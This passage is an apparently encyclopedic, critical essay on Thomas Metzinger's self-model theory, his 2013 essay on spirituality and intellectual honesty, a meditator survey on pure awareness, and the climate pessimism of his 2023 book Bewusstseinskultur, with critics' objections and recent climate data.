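# Thomas Metzinger's "Bewusstseinskultur" and intellectual honesty in the age of AI

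## Metzinger's work on the self and the origins of the two texts

Bewusstseinskultur, or "culture of consciousness", is the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's name for a culture that uses evidence to examine its members' mental states, judge them ethically and cultivate the valuable ones. It is also the title of his short 2023 book, in which he asks how people can keep their self-respect while humanity fails to deal with a climate crisis it has long understood. Part of the book originated in his 2013 essay "Spirituality and Intellectual Honesty", which argues that science and a spirituality without religion both stem from the refusal to lie to oneself.

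Metzinger was born in Frankfurt in 1958 and held a chair of theoretical philosophy in Mainz until 2019. His website lists his main fields as philosophy of mind, cognitive science and applied ethics. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020. In *Bewusstseinskultur*, Metzinger (2023) reports that he has meditated twice a day for more than 46 years. Both texts draw on his theory of the self, and the book also draws on his research with other meditators.

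### The self-model

Metzinger calls his account the self-model theory of subjectivity. He set it out in German in 1993, at great length in English in *Being No One* (2003), and for a general audience in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009).

Metzinger's theory of the self starts from the idea that the brain represents the world in order to move around in it, and that one of the things it represents is the organism it belongs to. This representation draws on many sources, including the senses, the emotions and constant signals from inside the body. Metzinger calls the conscious part of it the phenomenal self-model. The self-model always receives input from the body, so it doesn't disappear the way a model of a chair does when a person stops perceiving or thinking about the chair. This permanent input makes it the fixed point around which the rest of experience is organized.

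The brain does not label its self-model as a model. Someone looking at a chair seems to see the chair itself, not the brain's representation of it. Metzinger calls such representations "transparent" because we look through them like a clean window. He holds in *Precis of Being No One* that people in ordinary waking states cannot realize that the content of their experience is in large part their own construction. The self-model is mostly transparent too, so the organism takes itself to be what the model shows and has the experience of being someone. The brain also models the relation between this someone and whatever it is attending to, which gives experience its first-person perspective, as in "*I* see the chair."

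In a summary for readers outside philosophy, Metzinger says that the experience of being a self exists, along with its changing contents, but that there is no separate thing that has the experience. *Being No One* puts this more bluntly on its first page, "No one ever was or had a self." *The Problem With Metzinger*, a hostile essay that quotes the line, objects that the book assumes realism, the view that there is a world independent of our minds, when a serious philosophy ought to argue for it. That is a fair complaint about the theory as metaphysics, but it matters less for the later texts, which mostly need the weaker claim that people can be badly wrong about their own minds without noticing.

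There is good reason to accept the weaker claim. Some patients with brain damage are unaware of a deficit that is obvious to everyone around them. According to Metapsychology's review of *Being No One*, the theory explains this sincere mistake in one of two ways. Either the damaged brain can no longer update its self-model, or it has an updated version that the patient cannot attend to.

Self-deception in the everyday sense involves a motive, since people believe something because believing it helps or comforts them. The patient, who only fails to recognize a model as a model, has no such motive. Metzinger uses evolutionary psychology to connect the two cases. In *Spirituality and Intellectual Honesty*, Metzinger (2013) argues that evolution produced useful false beliefs as well as accurate ones, and that positive illusions and repression help to hold the self-model together by keeping certain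 bad news out of it. Because the self-model is transparent, a useful falsehood about oneself would feel like a fact rather than a belief one might question. Metzinger accordingly insists that feeling certain is different from being certain, and that even direct observation of one's own consciousness can mislead. He gives a more technical treatment of self-deception in a 2015 paper with Iuliia Pliushch.

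Metzinger treats spirituality and intellectual honesty as properties of whole persons. This avoids most of the puzzle of who is lying to whom in self-deception if nobody has a self, because a person can hold on to a belief against the evidence whether or not there is a self inside.

### Pure awareness and the meditator study

If the brain adds the self to experience, experience might continue when the brain leaves the self out. Contemplative traditions have described states of this kind for more than two thousand years. Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, use the term "pure awareness" for the experience of consciousness as such, in which the meditator is aware of being aware without forming any concept of it. Many descriptions add that the state has no other content. Their project's working hypothesis is that a minimal form of experience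 exists with no sense of time, place, agency, life story or first-person perspective. Finding such an experience would be important for the self-model theory because it would mean that a person can be conscious without experiencing a self.

Metzinger and Alex Gamma, a researcher at the University Hospital of Psychiatry in Zurich, looked for such experiences with an online survey in five languages. Metzinger drew up its 92 questions from the literature and with the help of advanced practitioners, mostly from Vipassana and Zen, two Buddhist forms of meditation. Between January and April 2020, he emailed the survey to committed meditators and asked them to pass it on. A wider call through social media followed. The first 1,000 people to answer every question could claim €50. Anyone who reported having had an experience of pure awareness had to choose one such experience and answer each question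 about it by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The questions covered whether they had experienced time, a sense of self or pain.

The survey drew 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. They came from people of 57 nations, though more than half lived in Germany. The median age was 52, and 77% meditated regularly. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 91.5% said they had experienced pure awareness at least once. This figure is weak evidence of how common the experience is among meditators, let alone in the general population, because people with nothing to report had little reason to take part.

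Gamma and Metzinger then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying dimension. They settled on twelve dimensions. Three cover what people treasure in the state: "Peace, Bliss and Silence", "Luminosity" and "Wakeful Presence". Four cover the ordinary experience of meditating, in which effort and stray thoughts persist: "Time, Effort and Desire", "Thoughts and Feelings", "Mental Agency", and "Sensory Perception in Body and Space". Another three are "Touching World and Self", "Witness Consciousness" (the sense of an impersonal observer) and "Pure Awareness in Dream and Sleep". The two that bear most directly on the self are "Self-Knowledge, Autonomous Cognizance and Insight" and "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". In the latter, people who described their experience as a void also tended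 to agree that it was like "an emptiness that has awoken to itself", and to deny a sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger take this as evidence for a kind of self-awareness in which awareness knows itself without an "I" that does the knowing.

The statistical support for the twelve factors is weaker than their names suggest. They explain 44% of the variation in the answers. Standard criteria gave anything from four to fourteen factors, and the researchers chose twelve partly because it made conceptual sense. On one common index of fit, where 0.95 or more counts as good, the model scored 0.875, and this fell to 0.707 when the researchers forced each question to belong to a single factor. As a check, they had also included two nearly identical questions about a "radiant" quality, and only about half the participants gave both questions answers within 10 points of each other.

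The study's self-reports show that many experienced meditators, looking back, recognize a past experience in certain descriptions, and that their answers form a rough pattern. They don't establish that the experience had those features at the time. Participants could choose an episode from decades ago, and memory is unreliable. The instructions asked for an experience that was especially salient or well remembered, which may have favored dramatic episodes over typical ones. The questionnaire supplied much of the vocabulary, and many participants had already spent years inside a tradition with its own vocabulary for these states, a problem the paper calls "theory contamination". For example, a Zen student who has read a lot about emptiness may well use that word to describe the experience.

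There is also a logical difficulty. If remembering an event from one's life means remembering it as something that happened to *me*, then it is odd to claim "I remember a state in which there was no me." Gamma and Metzinger suggest that the brain may store a selfless state and mistakenly add a self when retrieving it later, but they concede that nobody has yet gathered the evidence.

They acknowledge nearly all of this and call their model tentative. The data are public, according to Gamma and Metzinger's *Correction* (2024), so others can analyze them. In his 2023 book, however, Metzinger writes that recent empirical data clearly demonstrate non-egoic forms of self-consciousness. If this questionnaire is the evidence, "clearly" is too strong. In lecture slides from 2025, he more modestly calls the same results "very first data points".

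The participants also described their experiences in their own words, and 841 of these reports were usable. More than 500 went into Metzinger's much larger book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), whose stated subject is why we need a new culture of consciousness and how to get one. According to New Books Network's page on the book, it ends on Bewusstseinskultur. In the critical article *Pure Consciousness and Bewusstseinskultur*, Schöllhorn-Gaar (2026) reads the book as making experiences of pure consciousness the foundation of the new culture. Metzinger is more guarded in the short book, where he recommends meditation warmly but also says that his own views on which states are valuable are irrelevant to the project.

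### From the 1994 paper to the English e-book

The word Bewusstseinskultur is much older than either text. Metzinger traces it to his 1994 paper "Bewusstseinsforschung und Bewusstseinskultur" (roughly, "Consciousness research and the culture of consciousness"), in the yearbook of a European college for consciousness studies. He published further papers in 1996, 1999 and 2003. (The 2023 book dates the coinage to "a quarter of a century ago", which is a few years short.) The papers' titles refer to brain research, neurotechnology and the future of medicine, but not to the climate. In the 2003 paper, *Der Begriff einer "Bewusstseinskultur"*, he offers the word as a provisional working concept, a single heading for different theoretical and practical responses to a problem that he thought was growing faster and faster.

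The theme of honesty has a separate history. Near the end of *The Ego Tunnel*, Metzinger suggested that the biggest theoretical challenge of the coming period might be whether intellectual honesty and spirituality can ever be reconciled. He took up the question in Berlin on November 27, 2010, in the final talk of a conference on meditation and science. The transcript already contains the essay's three theses about religion, spirituality and science, almost word for word, and defines intellectual honesty as being unwilling to lie to oneself. But Metzinger opened the lecture by asking meditation researchers how their findings relate to the religious traditions that meditation came from, while he opens the essay with climate change.

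Metzinger published the German essay, *Spiritualität und intellektuelle Redlichkeit*, himself in January 2013, free of charge. An English version followed the same year, and he kept revising it, with versions dated June 2014 and July 2017. He describes the essay as an epilogue to *The Ego Tunnel* and warns that, for the sake of simplicity, it stays below the level of academic philosophy. In its new opening, he predicts that people will increasingly see themselves as failing beings, who understand what global warming will do and still cannot act together in time. He then asks, almost in passing, whether a personal ethical stance could support an individual even if humanity as a whole fails. The 2023 book is largely an attempt to answer that question.

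Berlin Verlag published *Bewusstseinskultur* in January 2023, and a German paperback followed in November 2024. The third chapter, about 60 of the text's roughly 180 pages, reworks the essay and keeps its title. The essay explained spirituality before honesty, but the book moves honesty, along with Kant's idea of a sincere intention to be truthful with oneself, into its opening chapter on self-respect and the planetary crisis. The second chapter introduces the concept from the 1990s, and the fourth applies it to the crisis.

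The English edition came out on November 28, 2025, and exists only as an e-book. Metzinger still lists the English print rights as available, while the Polish and Dutch editions are sold in print. Long excerpts had already appeared in English in 2023, in a translation put online by the MIND Foundation, which has Metzinger on its scientific advisory board. That translation makes cuts and small changes to the German but keeps every step of the argument. The news that the catastrophe is irreversible will reach the internet "at some point" in the German, but "early on" in the English. The hope that some of the proposed solutions might perhaps be scalable becomes a statement that they should be. *Das geistige Gemeinwohl*, which can equally mean the common good of the mind, is translated as "the spiritual common good", which may make the book sound a little more religious to English readers than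 to German ones.

Metzinger's 2025 English edition of *Bewusstseinskultur* seems to keep to it as well. The publisher's description and the bookseller's record of the e-book both repeat the argument that the growth model leads to catastrophe, that only damage control is left, and that people need a culture that works for individuals as well as for societies. The subtitle is new and promises to show readers "how to protect your self-respect and fail gracefully". This changes the emphasis more than the content, since the last chapter of the German text already said that people may have to learn to fail with grace.

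## The 2013 essay on honesty, spirituality and religion

Metzinger opens the essay with two changes in how human beings see themselves. One comes from global warming, which he calls the first crisis that everyone experiences at the same time and through the same media. He thinks it exceeds the present cognitive and emotional abilities of our species, and he therefore predicts that people will come to see themselves as "failing beings". He expects that over the coming decades they will recognize even their own inability to act on what they know, but that recognizing this inability won't be enough to change it.

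Metzinger attributes the failure to psychology, especially to evolved mechanisms of self-deception. He doesn't discuss a rival explanation, which is that a government can accept all of climate science and still wait for other governments to bear the cost of cutting emissions. This involves no self-deception, so to the extent that it is the problem, more honesty won't solve it.

The other change comes from science. Genetics, neuroscience and evolutionary psychology increasingly explain mental abilities as natural properties with a biological history, and many people take this as an insult. Metzinger doubts that the new knowledge will do much to curb the climate crisis. But he wonders whether a single personal attitude, a spirituality without religious belief, could meet both challenges. The rest of the essay examines whether such a spirituality is coherent.

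### The three theses

Metzinger argues that the opposite of religion is spirituality, not science. He also argues that intellectual honesty is a special case of the spiritual stance, and that science and spirituality, in their purest forms, grow out of the same idea of how one ought to conduct one's mind.

Metzinger begins his account of spirituality with the people in Western countries who, since the Second World War, have taken up meditation, yoga or tai chi outside the churches. They care more about practice than doctrine, and he thinks they practice to gain knowledge of their own consciousness. This knowledge comes from experience, and nobody can put it into sentences or argue for it. Since there is no agreed doctrine to check it against, the classical test of real progress is whether the practitioner leads an ethical life. Metzinger sums up the spiritual stance as "an ethics of inner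 action for the sake of self-knowledge."

Metzinger also takes an idea from Jiddu Krishnamurti, the Indian teacher who in 1929 dissolved the order that his followers had founded for him as the coming "World Teacher". Krishnamurti described spirituality as the incorruptibility of the self. Metzinger takes this to mean resisting both people who try to tie meditation to a metaphysical theory and rationalists who dismiss every non-scientific way of knowing on principle, and above all being incorruptible toward oneself.

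A thought may turn up uninvited, but a person can refrain from holding on to it as a belief. Small children gradually learn to control their emotions and attention, but many adults, Metzinger says, never fully learn to control what they believe. Intellectual honesty is the practice of this control, and meditation trains a closely related skill, noticing an impulse or a thought without going along with it. Both increase what he calls mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own attention, thoughts and acceptance of beliefs. So honesty too is an ethics of inner action for the sake of knowledge, and he concludes that it is a special case of spirituality.

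The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument shifts from "self-knowledge" to "knowledge". A geologist who gives up a favorite theory when the evidence contradicts it is being intellectually honest, but she is learning about rocks, not herself. Later in the essay, Metzinger describes spirituality more broadly, as an unconditional desire for knowledge. With that definition the conclusion follows, but nearly every honest inquirer counts as spiritual. He accepts this, saying that serious scientists are often truly spiritual people even if many would deny it.

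Weichlein (2024), in *Sind religiöse Einstellungen intellektuell unredlich?* ("Are religious attitudes intellectually dishonest?"), finds this presumptuous. He is responding to the 2023 book, in which Metzinger repeats the argument. Weichlein objects that a philosopher may have all the right intellectual virtues and still refuse to be called spiritual. Metzinger could reasonably reply that people can be brave without thinking of themselves as brave. Weichlein's other objection is harder to answer. He suspects that Metzinger has changed the subject, because most people mean much more by spirituality than a careful way of forming beliefs.

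Gäb's (2023) comparison of four philosophers of godless spirituality supports him. *Was ist atheistische Spiritualität?* ("What is atheist spirituality?") discusses Metzinger, Ronald Dworkin, André Comte-Sponville and Robert Solomon, and concludes that spirituality is a lasting attitude to reality as a whole, with a deep and solemn emotional tone and a sense that things matter in themselves. Metzinger says little about that tone. Gäb reads Metzinger as combining rationalism and mysticism, which are usually considered opposites. The rationalism explains why honesty belongs to spirituality, but most of what people ordinarily mean by "spirituality" comes from the mysticism.

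### Locke, Kant, Nietzsche and Clifford

Metzinger supports the third thesis with a short history of intellectual honesty, which begins as a religious duty. John Locke wrote in 1690 that a person who believes without a reason disobeys God, who gave us our faculties so that we could avoid error. Locke also thought that honesty requires modesty, because our faculties cannot settle some questions, such as whether the soul is immortal.

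Immanuel Kant considered truthfulness a duty to ourselves and called a breach of it an "inner lie". Metzinger most values Kant's idea that the *intention* to be honest with oneself must be sincere, because he finds the same sincerity in spiritual practice. Friedrich Nietzsche then turned honesty against its religious origins. He called it the "last virtue" of the Greco-Christian tradition, in which people had learned to be truthful before God. On Metzinger's reading, people who take that lesson seriously enough eventually admit that they have no evidence of God's existence.

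The British mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford turned the ideal into a general principle in 1877. Metzinger gives it as two rules:

- "It is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."
- It is equally wrong, for anyone at any time, to ignore evidence relevant to one's own beliefs or to reject it carelessly.

Philosophers call this position evidentialism. Metzinger contrasts it with dogmatism, the view that one may keep a belief simply because one already has it, and with fideism, the view that one may keep a belief without evidence and even against strong evidence. He regards fideism as a refusal to apply any ethics to one's inner life and calls it the classical standpoint of organized religion.

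Weichlein notes that this leaves out the positions in between. He also refers to William James's essay "The Will to Believe", the best-known answer to Clifford. James argued that finding truths and avoiding errors are different goals, and that someone who cares only about avoiding errors will miss some truths. Metzinger doesn't discuss this argument, although it challenges the rule his criticism of religion depends on.

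Metzinger acknowledges that strict rationalism also has a problem. He quotes the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who observed that anyone who accepts only what argument or experience can support must also reject that principle, since neither can support it. Metzinger sides with Popper's more modest "critical rationalism", whose adherents admit that the decision to be rational has no ultimate justification. This brings reason a little closer to faith, but the important difference is that a critical rationalist keeps looking for mistakes, while a fideist in Metzinger's sense has decided in advance that nothing will count as one.

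The third thesis comes down to two shared commitments, an unconditional desire for truth and truthfulness toward oneself. Scientists act on them by letting data overturn their theories and assuming no more than an explanation needs, and meditators do so by looking closely at their own experience. This is plausible as a description of science and meditation at their best. It doesn't show that meditation catches errors as well as science does, because scientists can check one another's results and a meditator's insight is private.

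### God, life after death and enlightenment

Metzinger applies the demand for honesty to three beliefs, the first of which is belief in God. He says that 2,500 years of Western philosophy have produced no convincing argument for God's existence, and that mystical experiences are not evidence in any strict sense. He also criticizes agnostics, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who say God exists, so suspending judgment is like calling oneself an agnostic about the Easter Bunny. He makes exceptions for agnostics who find the concept of God too unclear to discuss and for those who find the question irrelevant to their spiritual practice.

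Weichlein thinks the comparison with the Easter Bunny is unfair because philosophers have proposed God, but not the Easter Bunny, as the single principle on which many separate explanations converge. Metzinger could answer that the comparison is only about the burden of proof. But then it works only if the arguments for God fail, and he asserts this without examining any of them. In an endnote, he concedes that some first-class philosophers disagree, and cites a survey with a strong bias toward English-language philosophy in which 72.8% called themselves atheists. Philosophers are presumably closer to unanimous about the Easter Bunny. Another endnote quotes Bertrand Russell's definition of intellectual integrity, which includes leaving a question undecided when the evidence is inconclusive. By that standard, an ordinary agnostic who finds the evidence inconclusive is doing what honesty requires.

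Metzinger has a better case against life after death, because here there is positive evidence. Human consciousness requires a working brain, and events in the brain determine what a person experiences. Neuroscientists are looking for the smallest set of brain properties sufficient for conscious experience, and according to Metzinger almost none of them believe that perception, memory or thought could continue without it. He also says that philosophers have proposed about nine models of the relation between mind and body since the Second World War, none of which assumes that a person can survive death. He asks readers to admit that this is where the inquiry stands, which would mean that salvation, if it is possible, has to happen in this life. He doesn't ask them to believe that the current theories are true, since nearly all past theories have turned out false.

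Weichlein objects that people always interpret scientific results against the background of a worldview. That is true, but it is not a reason to expect an afterlife.

The third belief, common among meditators, is that there is a single final state called enlightenment. Metzinger finds no good reason to think so. Christian mystics describe their experiences differently from one another and from yogis and Zen monks, and Buddhist philosophers have never agreed on what enlightenment is. Reports of a state without a self also raise the puzzle about memory that he later took up with Gamma. He is scathing about Western seekers who think they know all about enlightenment from New Age bookshops. He holds his own side to the same standard as the churches, requiring anyone who publicly claims that a state of consciousness provides knowledge to explain what that knowledge is.

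### Adaptive delusional systems

Metzinger introduces the term "adaptive delusional system" to explain why people hold religious beliefs on such poor evidence. In psychiatry, he says, a delusion is an obviously false belief that a person holds with great certainty and won't correct in response to arguments or evidence. A delusional system is a network of such beliefs, which many people can share. It is adaptive if it helps them cope with a new danger, such as the discovery that they are going to die. He traces religion back to burial rites and ancestor cults, which he sees as ways of denying death, and calls religious beliefs "metaphysical placebos". They comfort individuals in the short term, but he blames them for wars, dictatorships and enormous suffering in the long term.

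Metzinger first presents evidence on evolved self-deception, drawing on a theory by the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers. In this theory, animals that deceive others are in an arms race with animals that detect deception, and liars tend to show signs that they are lying. Someone who believes their own lie doesn't show these signs, so natural selection can favor self-deception as a means of deceiving others. Metzinger adds that the self-model could have evolved partly for this purpose.

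Metzinger also has his own hypothesis about belief in gods. As a group grows, its members can no longer all see who isn't doing their share. An invisible person who sees everything, represented in each member's mind, would solve this problem with little effort. Metzinger cites studies in which belief in punishing gods becomes more common as groups grow larger and cooperation more complex. The correlation fits his hypothesis, but it would also arise if large societies produced such gods for other reasons.

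One of his everyday examples is weaker. Parents say that children have made their lives happier and more meaningful, but according to surveys they have fewer positive emotions and more depression than people without children. Metzinger takes this as a sign of self-deception. That may be partly true, but a tired and worried parent can truthfully say that life has more meaning than before.

The second body of evidence is terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death conflicts with the instinct for self-preservation and could cause paralyzing fear, so people protect themselves with a worldview that gives them security and self-esteem. Metzinger reports that the less people can repress the thought of death, the more strongly they identify with their ideology, and in the 2017 version he calls the theory well established. Its experimental basis now looks less secure. In a classic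 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death preferred a pro-American author to a critic of the country more strongly than other participants did. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, reported in 2022 that its laboratories could not reproduce this effect, with or without the original researchers' help. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. The failed replication casts doubt on the mechanism Metzinger describes, but it doesn't settle whether religion comforts people who fear death.

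Even if all this evidence held up, it would not show that religion is a delusion. By the psychiatric definition, a delusion has to be false, and Metzinger says that God could still exist even if all the theories about how religion evolved were true. His arguments about evidence show at most that belief in God is unsupported, not that it is false. "Adaptive comforting belief" would describe what the evidence supports without the polemical force of "delusion", which Metzinger says he doesn't intend.

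Metzinger argues that nobody is to blame for having a brain prone to self-deception, but anyone who finds this out acquires a duty to study how self-deception works and to resist it. He also warns himself and others that intellectual honesty could itself become an ideology, and that people who are proud of their honesty may be the last to notice.

### The principle of self-respect

Metzinger admits that facing all this is emotionally difficult. A person who has given up God and the afterlife, and who also expects humanity to fail on the climate, may reasonably ask why honesty is still worth the trouble. Metzinger answers with the principle of self-respect. He argues that an ethical stance doesn't depend on a promise of success. Even if events slip out of our control, we should go on seeking knowledge, both in thought and in silent attention, because otherwise we would give up our dignity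 and our respect for one another and for ourselves. By self-respect he means valuing ourselves as beings who can suffer, reason, take moral responsibility and create knowledge.

The principle fills a gap in Metzinger's case against comforting beliefs. His argument from wars and dictatorships hardly applies to a dying woman who expects to see her husband again, since her belief is unlikely to harm anyone else. If she is wronging anyone, it is herself, and according to the principle the wrong is a loss of dignity and autonomy. But Metzinger doesn't really argue that dignity depends on knowledge in this way. He calls the desire for knowledge "the only option", although people also keep their self-respect by looking after others or keeping a promise. The principle will convince readers who already feel that fooling themselves is degrading, but it may not convince others.

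### Knowledge that cannot be put into words

Weichlein sees a contradiction at the center of the project. Metzinger endorses Clifford's rule against believing anything on insufficient evidence. Yet he also speaks of a spiritual knowledge that doesn't consist of true sentences and that nobody can communicate in language or justify by argument. Weichlein doesn't object to a broader concept of knowledge that includes inner experience, but he thinks an evidentialist like Metzinger can't consistently use it.

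On one reading there is no contradiction, because Clifford's rule governs beliefs, and a meditator who rests in silent awareness without drawing any conclusion from it hasn't adopted one. If she then announces that she has discovered the true nature of reality, the rule applies to her like everyone else. Metzinger says as much when he demands an explanation from anyone who makes public knowledge claims.

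On this reply, though, meditative knowledge asserts nothing, so it is more like knowing how coffee tastes than like finding something out. Metzinger wants more than this, because he describes spirituality as liberation through *insight* into oneself, and an insight can be mistaken. Once the meditator concludes that she has no self, she needs evidence, and her experience alone won't be enough if introspection is as unreliable as he says. The reply also protects some believers. If a wordless experience is compatible with intellectual honesty as long as one infers nothing from it, this applies to prayer as well as meditation. Weichlein suggests that religious experiences, too, might hint at something or show it without proving it.

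### Religion as the opposite of spirituality

All three critics reject the first thesis, or at least find it too sharp. Weichlein calls the separation of religion from spirituality arbitrary, since both words can cover almost anything. He cites psychological studies that distinguish defensive believers, who tend to be narrow-minded and intolerant, from questioning believers, who tend to be open and intellectually modest. This openness is very close to what Metzinger means by spirituality. Gäb reaches a similar verdict by comparing concepts. He finds that religious and atheist spirituality are related, and argues that religious beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a spiritual attitude. Dworkin holds that a deep sense of objective value is what makes an attitude religious, with or without a god, and Solomon sees egoism as the opposite of spirituality.

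Metzinger can reply that he is defining his terms. He uses "religion" to mean dogmatic or fideist belief, which he admits is a simplistic sense of the word. He also grants that churches contain small niches of real spirituality and that much of what people call spirituality is really religion. Under these definitions, the questioning believer counts as spiritual and is not a counterexample to the first thesis. But the thesis is then nearly empty, because it means only that wanting to know is the opposite of refusing to find out.

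Metzinger also draws a conclusion about actual people, writing that theologians and representatives of organized religions of any type "simply cannot have" intellectual honesty. No definition can establish that, and his own historical account includes a counterexample in Locke, who demanded reasons for belief because he thought God required it.

Viertbauer (2026) raises a different objection in *On Perception and Pure Consciousness*. He argues that Metzinger can oppose religion to spirituality only by equating religion with theism, and he offers the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher's view as an alternative. Schleiermacher understood religion as feeling and "Anschauung", a kind of direct intuition. If Schleiermacher was right, people can interpret spiritual experience religiously without accepting a theory about a divine person.

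The objection only partly fits the essay, because Metzinger defines religion there by how people hold their beliefs, not by what they believe. It does apply to his choice of test cases, two of which are doctrines about God and the soul. He could fairly answer that many churchgoers believe these doctrines and few have replaced them with Schleiermacher's intuition. But he cannot accuse those few of dishonesty, because they assert no more than his meditators do.

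Metzinger met his critics at a symposium in Vienna in June 2024, and a theological journal published the revised papers in March 2026. Lang and Viertbauer (2026) report in their *Editorial* that Gäb, in a new contribution, treats Metzinger's spirituality as growing out of rationality and again finds it less opposed to religion than it first appears. In his 34-page reply, *Replik* (2026), Metzinger names Gäb and Viertbauer among the critics he addresses, although his stated aim is to clarify the idea of minimal phenomenal experience. According to Lang and Viertbauer, he still insists that as a naturalist he must also remain a critic of religion.

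## The 2023 book on the planetary crisis and how to live with failure

In the essay, Metzinger asked his readers to be honest about God, death and enlightenment. In the first chapter of *Bewusstseinskultur*, he applies the same demand to the climate and concludes that optimism is no longer honest. He thinks the most reasonable assumption is that climate change will be catastrophic and largely uncontrolled for decades and centuries. The rest of the book is about how to live with that assumption and keep working.

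### The case against optimism

In 2023, Metzinger granted that it was still physically possible to hold warming below 1.5°C, or perhaps 2°C. But something physically possible can still be psychologically or politically impossible, given how our minds evolved and what existing governments are like. Weichlein accepts this distinction and suggests that the German climate activists Luisa Neubauer and Alexander Repenning, who call themselves "possibilists", may have overlooked it.

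According to Metzinger, optimists systematically underestimate three kinds of inertia. The climate system responds slowly, so sea levels will rise for centuries even if emissions stabilize. Societies also respond slowly, and ethicists of technology call the dangerous delay between a new risk and an adequate response the "pacing gap". The third kind of inertia is in the human mind. Parts of its structure are fairly rigid, and it evolved in a world where greed, envy and the drive for dominance helped people to reproduce. It also copes badly with a disaster that starts almost invisibly, develops slowly and may then accelerate. Most of the things he can imagine stopping the catastrophe in the foreseeable future are themselves disasters, such as a nuclear war that cools the planet or an engineered pandemic that shuts down industry.

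In the interview *Der menschliche Geist scheint in der Klimakatastrophe seinen Meister gefunden zu haben* ("The human mind seems to have met its master in the climate catastrophe"; Metzinger and Schouwink, 2023), Metzinger illustrates the physical inertia by comparing climate change to a car traveling at 100 km/h that would roll on for centuries after we switched off the engine. The comparison works well for sea levels but is misleading for temperature. *Is There Warming in the Pipeline?* (MacDougall and colleagues, 2020) compared 18 climate models and found that the average temperature changes little in the 50 years after carbon dioxide emissions stop. Most future warming therefore depends on future emissions, and the case for pessimism rests mainly on the inertia of societies and minds.

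Metzinger also criticizes *Zweckoptimismus*, or calculated optimism, which people adopt because it is useful. He admits that optimism improves people's mood, motivation and stamina, and that it helps leaders attract followers, who like to hear that everything is still possible. But he thinks that people who publicly demand what they privately consider hopeless become hypocrites, and that hypocrisy destroys trust. The inner conflict also drains their energy, and he says it almost always ends in burnout and bitterness. In the interview he compares this to the left in the last century, when disappointed activists withdrew into private life or turned to esoteric beliefs, cynicism or terrorism.

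The argument is a good objection to people who profess a confidence they don't have, but not to someone who thinks success is unlikely, says so, and campaigns for it anyway, since she is neither lying nor an optimist. Metzinger cites no study for the claim that calculated optimism almost always leads to burnout, and activists also burn out from overwork, infighting and losing.

### What has happened since 2023

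Temperatures have borne out his pessimism about limiting warming to 1.5°C. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, reported in January 2026 that 2025 was about 1.47°C warmer than the preindustrial average, after 1.6°C in 2024. The years 2023 to 2025 were the first three-year period to average more than 1.5°C. The *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, an annual assessment by scientists from many countries, projected that fossil carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 1.1% in 2025 to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. At that rate, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C would last about four years, and the budget for 2°C about 25.

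The longer trend is less bleak. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. They have made progress, but far too slowly to meet their own targets.

"Failure" is therefore a crude word for what is happening. Humanity has almost certainly failed to stay below 1.5°C, but a world at 2.3°C would be very different from one at 3.5°C, and which one people get still depends on what they do. Metzinger allows for this more when he speaks of damage limitation than when he writes about humanity failing as a whole.

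### The panic point

Metzinger predicts that most ordinary people will one day suddenly grasp, emotionally as well as intellectually, that everything they heard about climate change for decades was true, and that it is now too late because the catastrophe is accelerating and irreversible. He calls this moment the "global panic point" and compares it to a tipping point in the climate system, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. He expects eco-terrorism, conspiracy theories, new religious and populist movements, mass migration and wars to follow, and the young to despise the old.

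Metzinger says that the panic point is certain to come, but that nobody can reliably predict when. This makes the prediction very hard to refute, because a believer can always say that the panic is still ahead. He also doesn't say how large a majority it takes, or how to tell whether people have understood something emotionally. The comparison with ice sheets doesn't help much, because physicists can describe the feedbacks that would make an ice sheet collapse, whereas Metzinger infers a psychological tipping point from the general complexity of minds and societies.

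There is also evidence that people may get used to the crisis instead. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies*, analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People soon stopped commenting on unusual temperatures when these recurred, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years. Getting used to warm winters is easier than getting used to famine, so the study doesn't rule out a panic. But someone who follows Clifford's rule about evidence should call the panic point plausible at most.

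Metzinger also asks who is to blame, and sorts people into four groups:

- The "enemies of humanity", probably fewer than a million people, knowingly caused or protected the damage. They include fossil fuel executives who hid what they knew, much of the finance industry, many of the very rich, and corrupt officials.
- The silent or silenced majority of victims live in poor countries. They had little information and almost no power to act.
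- The "friends of humanity" develop new technologies and sustainable ways of living. Their numbers are growing, but he thinks they can't prevent the catastrophe, and their main problem is exhaustion.
- The well-informed silent majority, mostly in rich countries, has known the facts for at least thirty years and changed little beyond its recycling.

Metzinger is hardest on the well-informed majority, who buy one last SUV "before it's too late". He expects them to claim later that they didn't know, as millions of Germans claimed after the Second World War. In a message to future readers, he writes that these people lacked self-respect and compassion and didn't care about those who would come after them.

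This is probably too simple. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Respondents could say yes without having to give any money, so the true figure may be much lower. Still, some of those who are willing may stay silent because they think nobody else would join in, and telling them that humanity is bound to fail could reinforce that belief.

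### A culture of consciousness

Metzinger's response to the crisis is to change what people value in their own experience. Classical ethics asks which actions are good, and he wants to ask which states of consciousness are good as well. His working definition of a Bewusstseinskultur has three parts:

- people take an ethical attitude to their own mental states;
- they systematically cultivate the states they judge valuable;
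- they embed these states in culture and society, in a continuing process based on reason and evidence.

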